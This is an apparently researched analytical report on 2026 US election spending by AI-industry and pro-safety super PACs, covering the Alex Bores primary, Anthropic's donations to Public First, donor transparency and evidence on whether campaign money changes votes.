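Public First's reported spending roughly doubled between 17 June and the reports after the primary. The group may have spent heavily in the last week, or the Associated Press may have counted only one of its committees. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged another $3.5 million. He said he acted because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates who seek common-sense regulation".

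Larsen's statement and Rogelberg's headline both treat OpenAI as the attacker, although its president and his wife, rather than the company, had given to the super PACs. The label "proxy war" also overstates Anthropic's share of the other side's funding. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-leads Public First, said the group had raised $30 million from nonprofits before Anthropic gave it $20 million.

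A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, had no stake in the AI dispute but spent $10 million supporting Lasher. Together with the $8 million spent against Bores, that made $18 million, almost exactly what outside groups spent in Bores's favour. Outside groups had spent more than $40 million on the race by primary day, according to Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground*. More than $26 million of it paid for advertisements, the second-highest advertising total for a House primary in recent history.

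### What the attack did to Bores's chances

Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came second with about 35 percent. Jack Schlossberg, John F. Kennedy's grandson, was a distant third. The network had defeated Bores, but Lasher was not an ally. He supports a moratorium on building data centres, which Bores did not support. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and in October he called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it was not "crazy" to argue that the network should have supported Bores.

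The attack may have cost Bores the seat. He lost by about four points, and $8 million of hostile advertising could have moved that many votes. Leading the Future's charge that he was a tool of Anthropic also spread beyond its own advertisements. Lasher raised the Anthropic and crypto money at the 4 June debate, and Schlossberg told Bores that he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". His rivals could make this argument because of the money spent in his defence, so some of that spending may have hurt him.

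But Lasher had strong advantages unrelated to AI. Nadler, his former boss, endorsed him, as did Hochul and Bloomberg. Rogelberg writes that he was expected to win, although Gizmodo reported that the last polls showed him level with Bores. Any one candidate in a field of eight was also more likely to lose than to win. A person familiar with AI groups' spending made this point to Scola in March, describing the network's plan as "Defeat one of eight candidates and call it a victory."

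Bores's allies argue that the attack made him a contender. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved and that the backlash took him "within a few thousand votes" of the seat. But low early numbers are normal for a little-known legislator running against a Kennedy, and he would probably have gained some of that support anyway as voters learned who he was.

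The timing suggests that the advertising war did not make Bores a leading candidate. City & State was already describing him and Lasher as front-runners in late January, when Think Big had reported spending less than $450,000 on advertising. Public First's super PAC did not begin advertising for Bores until February. Publicity from the November announcement, his record and his early fundraising may already have helped him.

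The attack did later bring him money. Carson helped set up Public First to counter Leading the Future, and Larsen said he had joined because of the threats. Without the attack, Bores would probably have had much less than $18 million in outside support and would have struggled to keep up with Lasher once Bloomberg's group started spending. Most likely, the network raised his profile and funding, and its advertisements then offset some of the gain. No published poll separates these effects, so it is impossible to say whether he would have done better if the network had ignored him.

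### Scott Wiener in California

Scott Wiener was a more obvious target than Bores because he had written both SB 1047 and SB 53. In 2026 he ran for Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco House seat, but Leading the Future did not spend a significant amount against him.

Wiener won 41 percent of the vote in the June primary, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, won 30 percent, and Saikat Chakrabarti won 18 percent after spending at least $8.8 million. Wiener then defeated Chan in November even though Pelosi had endorsed Chan, CBS News reported in *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026).

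Campaign filings show at least $18 million in spending to back Wiener and $5 million to back Chan, according to *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* (Zhou and Gilman, 2026). Public First Action, the nonprofit in the Public First network, gave $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC that spent much of its money attacking Chakrabarti, according to the website Legis1. In October, Public First Action put another $3 million behind Wiener. *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026) noted that the gift might exceed everything Chan's own campaign had raised.

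Those two gifts come to less than a fifth of the money behind Wiener, and he had led by 11 points in the primary before the larger one arrived, so AI safety money probably did not decide the race. His other supporters included many technology and crypto executives, according to Legis1. They may have backed him for reasons unrelated to AI safety, which also makes it hard to treat the contest as a vote on AI regulation.

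The network has not explained why it did not campaign against Wiener. The support it lost after the New York primary cannot be the reason, because California voted three weeks earlier. Wiener was well known in San Francisco and had rich supporters in the technology industry, so an attack would have been expensive and likely to fail. Bores, by contrast, had represented a single Assembly district for three years when the network targeted him.

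### Doug Fiefia and the White House

Fiefia, a Utah state representative who once worked at Google, faced pressure from the Trump administration rather than a super PAC. His bill, HB 286, would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and would have protected employees who reported dangers. A House committee approved it unanimously (Associated Press, *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI*, 2026).

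On 12 February 2026 the White House sent the Republican leader of the Utah Senate a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). It said the administration was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill" that goes against its AI agenda, and gave no legal argument. Officials had also spoken to Fiefia several times over two weeks, urging him to drop the bill but proposing no changes to it, according to Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026).

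The House never held a final vote. Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that the Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to set the bill aside during the floor debate, days after the memo. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, which supported the bill, told Axios that the memo had created "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it" (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026). The timing supports her account, since the unanimous committee vote suggests that the bill had been in good shape. But some Utah Republicans had their own objections to the bill. Senator Daniel McCay said it would have driven AI companies out of the state.

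On 3 March, more than 50 Republican legislators elsewhere, from 22 states, asked Trump to ease the pressure, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), a law firm's newsletter. They pointed to the exceptions in his own December order on state AI laws. Even so, Florida's House refused to take up an AI bill that Governor Ron DeSantis supported and the state Senate had passed. The Associated Press reported that bills in Louisiana and Missouri had stalled because of the administration's resistance.

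Fiefia then challenged McCay for a seat in the state Senate, made AI regulation the centre of his campaign, and criticised AI super PACs and their donors. On 23 June, the day Bores lost, Fiefia won the Republican primary with 69 percent of the vote in an early count reported by the Daily Herald, a Utah newspaper. A local observer quoted in KSL's *How a data center helped topple one of Utah's most powerful lawmakers* attributed the win to Fiefia's fundraising and hard work. His opposition to the White House did not prevent him from winning, but the result does not show that Republican voters chose him because of AI.

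No press account of Fiefia's race reports an attack by Leading the Future, although the network was active in Utah at the time. Think Big had spent $450,000 supporting Ben McAdams in a congressional primary, according to Deseret News (2026). FEC records would not show spending on a state race, so the evidence that the network did not attack Fiefia is weaker than the evidence that it did not attack Wiener.

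The White House used its authority over fellow Republicans to stop bills before they passed, at almost no cost. Leading the Future, the super PAC network, had no such authority in a Democratic state, and it campaigned against Bores in his next election, after the legislature had passed his bill. Trump's staff were also irritated with the network, so there is little reason to treat the memo and the New York advertisements as parts of one campaign.

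### Evidence for a pattern

Leading the Future treated four sponsors of state AI safety bills very differently.

| Sponsor | Bill | Race in 2026 | Leading the Future's spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | RAISE Act | US House, New York | $8.2 million against | Lost the primary |
| Micah Lasher | RAISE Act (co-sponsor) | US House, New York | None reported | Won the seat |
| Scott Wiener | SB 1047 and SB 53 | US House, California | None significant | Won the seat |
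| Doug Fiefia | HB 286 | State Senate, Utah | None reported | Won the primary |

The network does not appear to have aimed to punish every sponsor, since it neither attacked Wiener nor tried to stop Lasher. It also spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, who co-sponsored a federal safety measure, the AI Kill Switch Act. That support is consistent with the network's demand for federal rules in place of state ones, but it fits poorly with a policy of opposing anyone who wants strict regulation.

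The network may have planned more attacks and then abandoned them. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico after the primary that it was unlikely to target another candidate in the same way. Its leaders did not celebrate Bores's defeat, and their election-night statement did not mention him. Carson said Public First would "welcome another fight" and suggested Colorado, where the state legislator Manny Rutinel was running for Congress on a promise to regulate AI. Leading the Future did not act on the suggestion.

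The single attack still worried other legislators. Fiefia and Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, co-chair an AI task force of younger state lawmakers that includes Bores. Priestley, who was running for her state's Senate, told Scola in March that the group was watching Bores's race. "We're all pretty nervous," she said. She said the industry's pressure had made the task force's members more willing to help one another.

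## Money spent in favour of AI regulation

Groups that want stricter AI rules spent more on the 2026 federal elections than Leading the Future did. Most of the money went through Public First, a network that two former congressmen founded in November 2025. Anthropic gave the network's nonprofit $40 million on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. The network's super PACs therefore relied on other donors, and the public does not know who gave most of that money.

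### How Public First works

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group, funds three super PACs. Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, presented the network as a counter to the technology industry's $100 million in election spending, according to a news report republished by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank. Citation Needed's *Public First* reports that Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans. The third, Public First PAC, may support either party but mostly passes money on. In the second quarter of 2026, it raised about $3.4 million and transferred $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, Axios reported.

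Leading the Future takes its large donations through its main super PAC, so FEC filings list the donors who pay for its election advertisements. Public First's donors can stay anonymous by giving to its nonprofit.

By the summer of 2026, the three super PACs had spent $23.3 million on 14 races, according to Citation Needed. They spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats, $13.2 million of it on Alex Bores. In the other races they spent well over twice as much supporting Republicans as supporting Democrats. In July the nonprofit also began a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

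Public First Action said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The New York primary fell within those ten days, and the organisers credited a backlash against the industry's super PACs. Anthropic had given only $20 million by then, so about $60 million must have come from other donors. No public filing confirms the total. Carson has said employees of OpenAI and Google were among the donors. When the network launched, Gizmodo, citing the *New York Times*, listed Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz among the people apparently involved, but his representative said neither he nor his philanthropic organisations were funding it.

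### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic announced its first gift of $20 million on 12 February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to groups that opposed AI safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). It wanted developers of the most powerful models to be more open about risks. It also wanted tighter controls on chip exports and rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic denied that these policies were for its own benefit, but critics dispute that denial.

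In April, Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using the gift to influence federal elections. Many news outlets had assumed that the money would pay for election advertising, and neither organisation had mentioned the restriction in two months of press coverage. Anthropic disclosed it only when Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. That ban is the most likely reason for the restriction, although Anthropic did not give a reason in its reply.

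Transformer underestimated Public First's donors other than Anthropic. It had argued that the misunderstanding made Public First look like a match for Leading the Future, and that the network might turn out to be a "paper tiger". But between April and June the nonprofit gave Jobs and Democracy nearly $10 million, none of which could have come from Anthropic.

Anthropic gave Public First Action another $20 million in July and said that the group could not use either gift to influence any federal, state or local election (Anthropic, 2026). It also called for stronger regulation than it had in February, saying that its models were improving so quickly that transparency was no longer enough. It said governments should be able to check companies' safety claims, fine companies and, where the risk of catastrophe was serious, block a model's release.

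The gifts can still affect elections indirectly despite the restriction. If Anthropic pays for staff and public education, other donors' money can go to the super PACs. Under the lawyers' rule of thumb for 501(c)(4) groups, each dollar spent on education also allows almost a dollar of election spending. Some of the education closely resembles campaigning. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking voters to call him about AI safeguards. The advertisement may not count as political work because it did not tell anyone how to vote.

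Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money to Public First PAC, a super PAC, in May. He had made only small political donations before, including $5,000 to a committee supporting Joe Biden in 2020, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

### Employees and smaller committees

Five other Anthropic employees gave Public First PAC about $2.15 million in June. The largest of these gifts, $999,900, came from Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff. Together with Amodei's $1 million, they made up more than 90 percent of what the super PAC raised that quarter. The employees gave their own money, although Citation Needed lists the gifts under Anthropic's name and describes the super PAC as mainly funded by the company.

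AI company employees also gave directly to candidates, who can spend the money on staff and organising as well as advertising. An individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 for each of the primary and general elections. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted more than $880,000 from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026 and more than $300,000 from OpenAI employees. Many of the largest donors at OpenAI appeared to work on AI safety, so a donor's employer is not a reliable guide to their position on regulation. Anthropic said its employees donated as private citizens.

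Anthropic employees had given $5.29 million to AI-related committees and candidates by mid-October, according to the *Anthropic* page of Transformer's campaign finance tracker. That included about $360,000 to AnthroPAC, the ordinary PAC that the company set up in April. Another $790,000 went to Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported Bores, all from one researcher, Daniel Ziegler. The tracker lists his gifts under two versions of his name.

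Several newer committees mainly attacked industry-backed candidates. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, described one of them as a $5 million super PAC of technology workers and unions when it launched in June. It reported less than $400,000 in cash at the end of that month, so the $5 million was probably a target or included pledges. By mid-October it had spent $1.2 million against candidates supported by Leading the Future, according to Hashim and Irwin. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, reported that its targets came from both parties and were in competitive districts. On the same day, the group Guardrails Action warned candidates to expect "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety rules, according to Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*. Leading the Future had made much the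 same threat to supporters of state AI laws a year earlier.

Tomorrow Together, run by Democratic strategists, announced $4 million in spending in October. *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, classes it and Guardrails Alliance as populists who worry mainly about who controls AI. Public First's donors worry more about catastrophic accidents and misuse. Published totals usually combine all these groups as "pro-safety", although the groups might want quite different laws.

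### The complaint about hidden donors

Public First asks AI companies to be more open but doesn't disclose most of its own donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that the nonprofit had given its super PACs at least $5.5 million by April. It gave them nearly $10 million more in the following quarter, for a total of about $15 million, or roughly three-quarters of what the super PACs had spent by the end of June.

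Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who openly gave $500,000, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is common and legal. Transformer acknowledges that the two kinds of transparency serve different purposes: transparency about AI models helps the public judge whether a model is dangerous, while transparency about donors helps prevent corruption. A group can consistently demand the first without practising the second, but voters cannot find out who paid for most of the advertisements.

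Before Colorado's primary at the end of June, Public First Action gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latinos. The fund spent $1 million supporting Manny Rutinel, a state legislator who wanted to regulate AI, and $1 million against his opponent, Shannon Bird. Its online advertisements focused on immigration, drug prices and voting rights. Neither group announced the gift before Rutinel won, and the fund did not have to report it until July, according to Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*.

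A spokesman for Public First Action confirmed the gift and said Latino Victory Fund had chosen the advertisements itself. The fund had endorsed Rutinel months earlier and may have been better at reaching voters in the district, which is 40 percent Latino. Those are good reasons to work with the fund, but they do not explain why Public First Action kept quiet about the gift until after the vote.

Leading the Future's disclosure also has gaps, both at its nonprofit and elsewhere. Perplexity, which Transformer describes as a government contractor, gave to the network through a legally separate company.

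### Where the networks disagree

Leading the Future and Public First disagree mostly about how strict a federal law must be before it overrides state laws. Leading the Future wants a national framework as soon as possible. Public First has fought attempts at preemption, but Carson told CNBC that if Congress passed a "comprehensive federal approach", preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". Anthropic took a similar position in its February announcement, opposing preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards.

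CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) found that both networks support some safeguards and want to protect children online. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, denied that the group opposed state laws and pointed to its support for the RAISE Act. But the group supported the act only after New York had weakened it and it could no longer be blocked.

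Congress could also set a federal minimum and let states go further. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, told CNBC that many Democrats had recently backed a children's online safety bill with a federal minimum for privacy. A federal minimum would satisfy many supporters of state laws, but it would not give developers the single national rule that Leading the Future wants, because each state could still add its own requirements.

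### Which side started it

Public First describes itself as a response to Leading the Future, which launched three months earlier. Cohen said that Leading the Future's political spending had motivated his gift. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) also reports that Public First's founders set out to counter Leading the Future's influence.

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. Without that support, he said, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily."

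But Anthropic had done little to promote state safety laws by then. Its support for SB 1047 was cautious, it had criticised the RAISE Act, and it had not yet endorsed SB 53. Its opposition to the federal moratorium fits Kovacevich's account better, but Anthropic was only one of many opponents. Legislators such as Bores and Scott Wiener would probably have written their bills without Anthropic. The Senate's rejection of the moratorium, eight weeks before Leading the Future launched, is a more likely trigger than anything Anthropic did.

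As Kovacevich points out, safety advocates were trying to influence policy before the super PACs existed. Much of the money came from philanthropy, especially Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder backed by Moskovitz. It funded research and policy groups, and such grants do not appear in lobbying reports unless the recipient lobbies. Coefficient Giving is also the main donor to Transformer, the source of much of the data on both networks. Transformer discloses this, and its repeated criticism of Public First suggests that the funding has not made it protective of the safety side.

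### Comparing the two sides

By late June 2026, pro-safety super PACs had spent nearly $28 million and their rivals $22 million. These figures, which Rogelberg took from Transformer's tracker, include allied committees such as Dream NYC. When only the two main networks are counted, Leading the Future spent more. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR story, gives OpenSecrets figures from the day before the New York primary, and CNBC gives totals for the end of the month. In April, Transformer's tracker showed the safety groups behind.

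| Super PAC spending, 2026 | Industry side | Pro-safety side | Groups included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April (Transformer) | $8.2 million | $3.6 million | All AI super PACs |
| 22 June (Michigan Public) | $23.5 million | $16.6 million | Two main networks |
| 26 June (Rogelberg) | $22 million | Nearly $28 million | All AI super PACs |
| 30 June (CNBC) | More than $24 million | $20 million | Two main networks |
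| 6 November (Gage) | $27.9 million | $44.4 million | All AI super PACs |

The pro-safety lead in June came entirely from the Bores race. In all other races combined, the industry side had spent about $14 million and the safety side about $9 million.

The November figure for the industry side is too low. Hashim and Irwin had already counted $28.4 million for Leading the Future three weeks earlier, and Citation Needed's post-election total is $37.3 million. By that total, the safety groups still outspent the industry side, but by about $7 million rather than $16.5 million.

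The cash held by Public First's three super PACs understates its resources, because it keeps most of its money in its nonprofit and transfers it when a super PAC needs it. The super PACs held only about $2.1 million at the end of June, while Citation Needed counted $51.2 million left in Leading the Future's network. The nonprofit said it had raised more than $100 million, including Anthropic's July gift. Leading the Future claimed $140 million in April for its whole network, but that appears to include $25 million that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later withdrew after protests from OpenAI staff, as Hashim and Irwin reported. Without that money, the total is about $115 million, so the two networks may have raised similar amounts. Public First was less free to use its money, since $40 million of it could not be spent on elections.

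The industry side is clearly ahead once Meta's $65 million for state elections is included. The Campaign Legal Center's total of more than $180 million in AI political giving can't be used to compare the sides, because it combines Anthropic's gifts with those of Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Anthropic and OpenAI spent similar amounts on lobbying in 2025, and Meta spent far more than either.

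## What the election spending achieved

The AI super PACs mostly supported candidates who were likely to win anyway, and those candidates won. In close races in the November 2026 general election, most of the industry's candidates lost in a Democratic landslide. Legislators kept proposing AI safety laws. Two of Leading the Future's founding backers had turned away from it before election day.

### The primaries

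Leading the Future's first results looked good. Its Republican arm supported Chris Gober in Texas, and he won his nomination in March. The network also spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout, who became the Republican candidate in North Carolina's 1st District, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Michigan Public reported that by late June the network had spent money on dozens of races, including some in Illinois, Georgia and Montana.

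Illinois also showed that this kind of money could fail. Crypto super PACs spent $10.3 million there against Juliana Stratton in the Democratic Senate primary and $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford in a House race, but both candidates won. White (2026) recalled in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it was unclear at the time whether voters were reacting against technology money or the super PACs had picked strong opponents.

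Some of Leading the Future's primary money went to candidates who hardly needed it. Think Big, its Democratic arm, spent more than $700,000 on Dan Koh in Massachusetts, who led his primary by 15 to 20 points (White, 2026, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*). Representative Ritchie Torres of New York was the only Democrat to receive more than $1 million from pro-AI groups, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Torres holds one of the safest Democratic seats in the country.

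### The general election

AI super PACs from both camps spent about $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, by White's count. Most of the money went into primaries. Sledge found that the two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries by late October, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores in New York. They had spent only $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026).

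By then, only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending, about $3 million, had gone to contested general election races. That was a seventh of what they spent on Bores's primary. Sledge thinks the networks held back because the public had turned against AI and data centres. A lack of money can't explain the low spending by Leading the Future, whose network had between just over $20 million and $34 million left, according to different estimates.

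The largest spending on a competitive general election race was in South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future, the network's super PAC for data centres, spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate, partly in her primary runoff. Sataua (2026) reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 percent to 46.7. White puts spending on the race at $4.1 million, apparently from an earlier count.

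The nickname may have lost Graham votes, but he could easily have been defeated without the AI industry's involvement. Democrats also won Senate seats that night in Texas, where the outside technology money came from crypto groups, and in Kansas, where AI groups spent only $81,000.

The table shows seven races in which AI groups spent money, with figures from Sataua and White.

| Race | Leading the Future | Pro-safety groups | Winner |
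|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Graham (R) | None listed | Andrews (D) |
| Montana 1st, House | $590,000 for Flint (R) | None listed | Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina 1st, House | $509,000 for Buckhout (R), in the primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Davis (D) |
| Florida 25th, House | $260,000 for Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Singer (R) | Moskowitz (D) |
| Colorado 8th, House | None listed | $600,000 against Evans (R); $977,000 for Rutinel (D), in the primary | Rutinel (D) |
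| Alabama 2nd, House | None listed | $960,000 for Marques (R), in the primary | Figures (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | About $270,000 for Ricketts (R) | Ricketts (R) |

A candidate's party predicts these results much better than AI money does. Democrats won all six races in which they had a candidate, and in Nebraska the Republican beat an independent. Leading the Future backed a Democrat who won in Florida and three Republicans who lost elsewhere. Public First backed Republicans who lost in Florida and Alabama and a Democrat who won in Colorado.

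Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that Gage lists as an ally of Leading the Future, spent about $2 million on Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost.

Safety groups also claimed more than the results support. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Gage reports that all 11 candidates targeted by two newer groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, lost. But if most of them were Republicans in close races, as Buckhout was, many would have lost in the landslide anyway.

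How much AI mattered to voters is also hard to judge. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But voters can call an issue a major factor and still vote for their usual party, and *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concluded that AI did not decide most people's votes outside some local races. Local ballot measures give clearer evidence of opinion because each covers one subject without party labels. Voters sided against the data centre industry in 40 of 41 such measures.

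Candidates thought the subject of AI would help them. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found Democratic advertisements about AI or the power of technology companies in 136 federal and governors' races, including one that attacked Buckhout for accepting the support of an AI super PAC. It found two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry, but it reasonably argues that campaigns usually test a message before they pay to broadcast it. It estimates that the Democratic advertisements cost $60 million, but that is less than 2 percent of the more than $4 billion that all sides spent on advertising for Congress.

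### Why a high win rate says little

Suppose a super PAC supports 20 candidates. It spends $100,000 on each of 18 candidates in safe seats, who each have a 98 percent chance of winning, and $4 million on each of two candidates in races that could go either way.

If the money has no effect, the super PAC should still expect to win about 18.6 of its 20 races, or 93 percent. If the money raises its candidates' chances in the two close races from 50 to 60 percent, which would be a large effect, it should expect 18.8 wins, or 94 percent. That difference is too small to detect in one election. If the super PAC wins all 18 safe seats and loses both close races, it can advertise a 90 percent win rate even though 82 percent of its money went to losing candidates.

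Fairshake's 2026 results look similar. The crypto network claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. White, who counted one race fewer, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million supported candidates who lost.

There is no separate breakdown of this kind for AI spending, but combined figures for crypto and AI super PACs show the same pattern. Safe bets made up 61 percent of the contests they entered but 18 percent of the money they spent. According to White's *Election results*, the super PACs got the result they wanted in primaries for 80 of 88 seats, but 28 percent of their money was spent on the losing side.

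A better test would compare each result with forecasts made before the spending began. Even then, a late swing like the one to the Democrats could hide an effect of the spending or be mistaken for one.

Spending on a safe seat can still help a donor if it makes the winner friendlier. Sledge suggested on The Intercept's podcast that the AI networks might want "a few friends in Congress", since a few members who can stop a bill may be as useful as members who can pass one. Win rates don't measure this benefit, because it would come after the election.

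### Research on money and votes

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own to study whether campaigns change how people vote. In a typical experiment, a campaign contacts a random group of voters by canvassing, post or telephone, and researchers compare their choices with those of similar voters the campaign did not contact. The best estimate of the average effect in general elections was zero.

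They found two exceptions. Campaigns could persuade people when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to find the voters who would care. In Oregon in 2008, for example, an abortion-rights group identified voters who shared its views and told them that the incumbent senator did not. Contacting voters long before election day also had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect faded before people voted.

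The result applies best to general elections, in which most voters follow their party. In primaries, every candidate has the same party label. Kalla and Broockman found signs of persuasion in primaries and ballot measure campaigns, although from fewer studies. The research therefore gives more reason to think that Leading the Future's $8 million affected the Bores primary than that the $4.8 million affected the South Carolina election.

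Super PACs also spend much of their money on television, which few of the experiments tested. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, studied elections from 2000 to 2018, partly by comparing neighbouring counties that received different amounts of advertising because they were in different television markets. They found that advertising changed votes, and had a much larger effect in races for Congress and state office than in presidential races. The average effect of zero in the experiments may therefore not apply to super PACs. But the effect of television advertising depends on having more of it than the other side, and in New York both sides spent millions.

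### Research on money and officeholders

*Quid Pro Quo? Corporate Returns to Campaign Contributions* (Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, 2020) used share prices to test whether companies benefit when candidates they have supported win. The first test compared share price changes after narrow victories and narrow defeats, because the outcomes of very close elections are nearly random. The second checked whether share prices moved with betting odds during Senate campaigns. Neither test found any benefit to the companies, and the estimates were precise enough to make large average benefits unlikely.

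This is fairly strong evidence about ordinary company PACs, which can give a candidate only $5,000 per election, but much weaker evidence about a super PAC that can spend $5 million. It also can't detect any effect of a threat. If both candidates in a race avoid AI regulation because they fear an attack, the industry gains the same amount whoever wins, so the result should not affect share prices. Leading the Future's main donors were also individuals, and OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had no publicly traded shares to study.

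Contributions seem to buy access. In an experiment that Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with local members who had donated to campaigns. The group told a random subset of the offices that the visitors were donors, and those offices were three to four times as likely to make a senior official available. A meeting doesn't guarantee a vote, but access is a plausible way for money spent on a safe seat to benefit the donor.

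### Legislators after November 2025

No legislator is publicly known to have dropped or softened an AI bill because of Leading the Future. Several AI bills failed in the 2026 state sessions, but journalists attribute those failures to the Trump administration's pressure on Republican states.

New York's RAISE Act is the closest candidate for a law that the election spending changed. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature agreed to weaken it in December, a few weeks after the network announced its campaign against Bores. However, the network was not targeting Hochul, and lobbyists had been pressing for changes since June. In Illinois, one of the four states where the network had planned to start, its own nonprofit ended up endorsing a safety bill.

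Legislators who supported regulation mostly became more outspoken. Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House helped to stop, said after winning his primary that he would continue his work on AI regulation in the state Senate: "The chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't." Axios concluded from the June primaries that challenging the industry was not "politically toxic".

By October, members of Congress were proposing so many AI laws that Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, expected Democrats to fight over which to adopt. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI three weeks before he won. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also said he supported a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue".

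The spending could still have had an effect earlier. A series of incidents with AI systems in the months before the election made regulation more popular, so politicians who kept quiet in the spring may have had less to fear by October. An earlier effect would also be hard to detect, because a legislator who decides not to introduce a bill leaves almost no evidence of that decision.

Researchers could use published amendments and sponsor lists to compare the safety bills of 2025 and 2026 and look for sponsors who withdrew. Public-records requests could turn up emails in which legislators or their staff mention the super PAC. Interviews with legislators who considered a bill and gave up would be more useful, if those legislators agreed to talk.

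Any drop in the number of bills in 2026 would be hard to attribute to the super PAC, mainly because President Trump signed his order against state AI laws only 24 days after the network named Bores. Comparing the parties would be one way to separate the effects of the order and the super PAC. White House pressure works mainly on Republicans, so a drop in bills sponsored by Democrats, especially in the states the network had named, would point more towards the super PAC.

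### What the backers said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed out of a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future before the network's biggest race was over. The network had said that he and his wife would give the money in early 2026, but they never did. In June, Brockman told OpenAI staff that he and his wife "have no plans to donate more at this time", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), which cites the *New York Times*.

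Brockman's message came on 11 June, ten days after OpenAI's public statement about the network and before the New York primary on 23 June, so it can't have been a judgement on the election results. He said the super PAC kept reflecting on OpenAI and had become a distraction for people there. He had also said in May that he didn't agree with all of the network's spending. Staff remained angry, and in July a group of OpenAI employees said they would give more than $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance.

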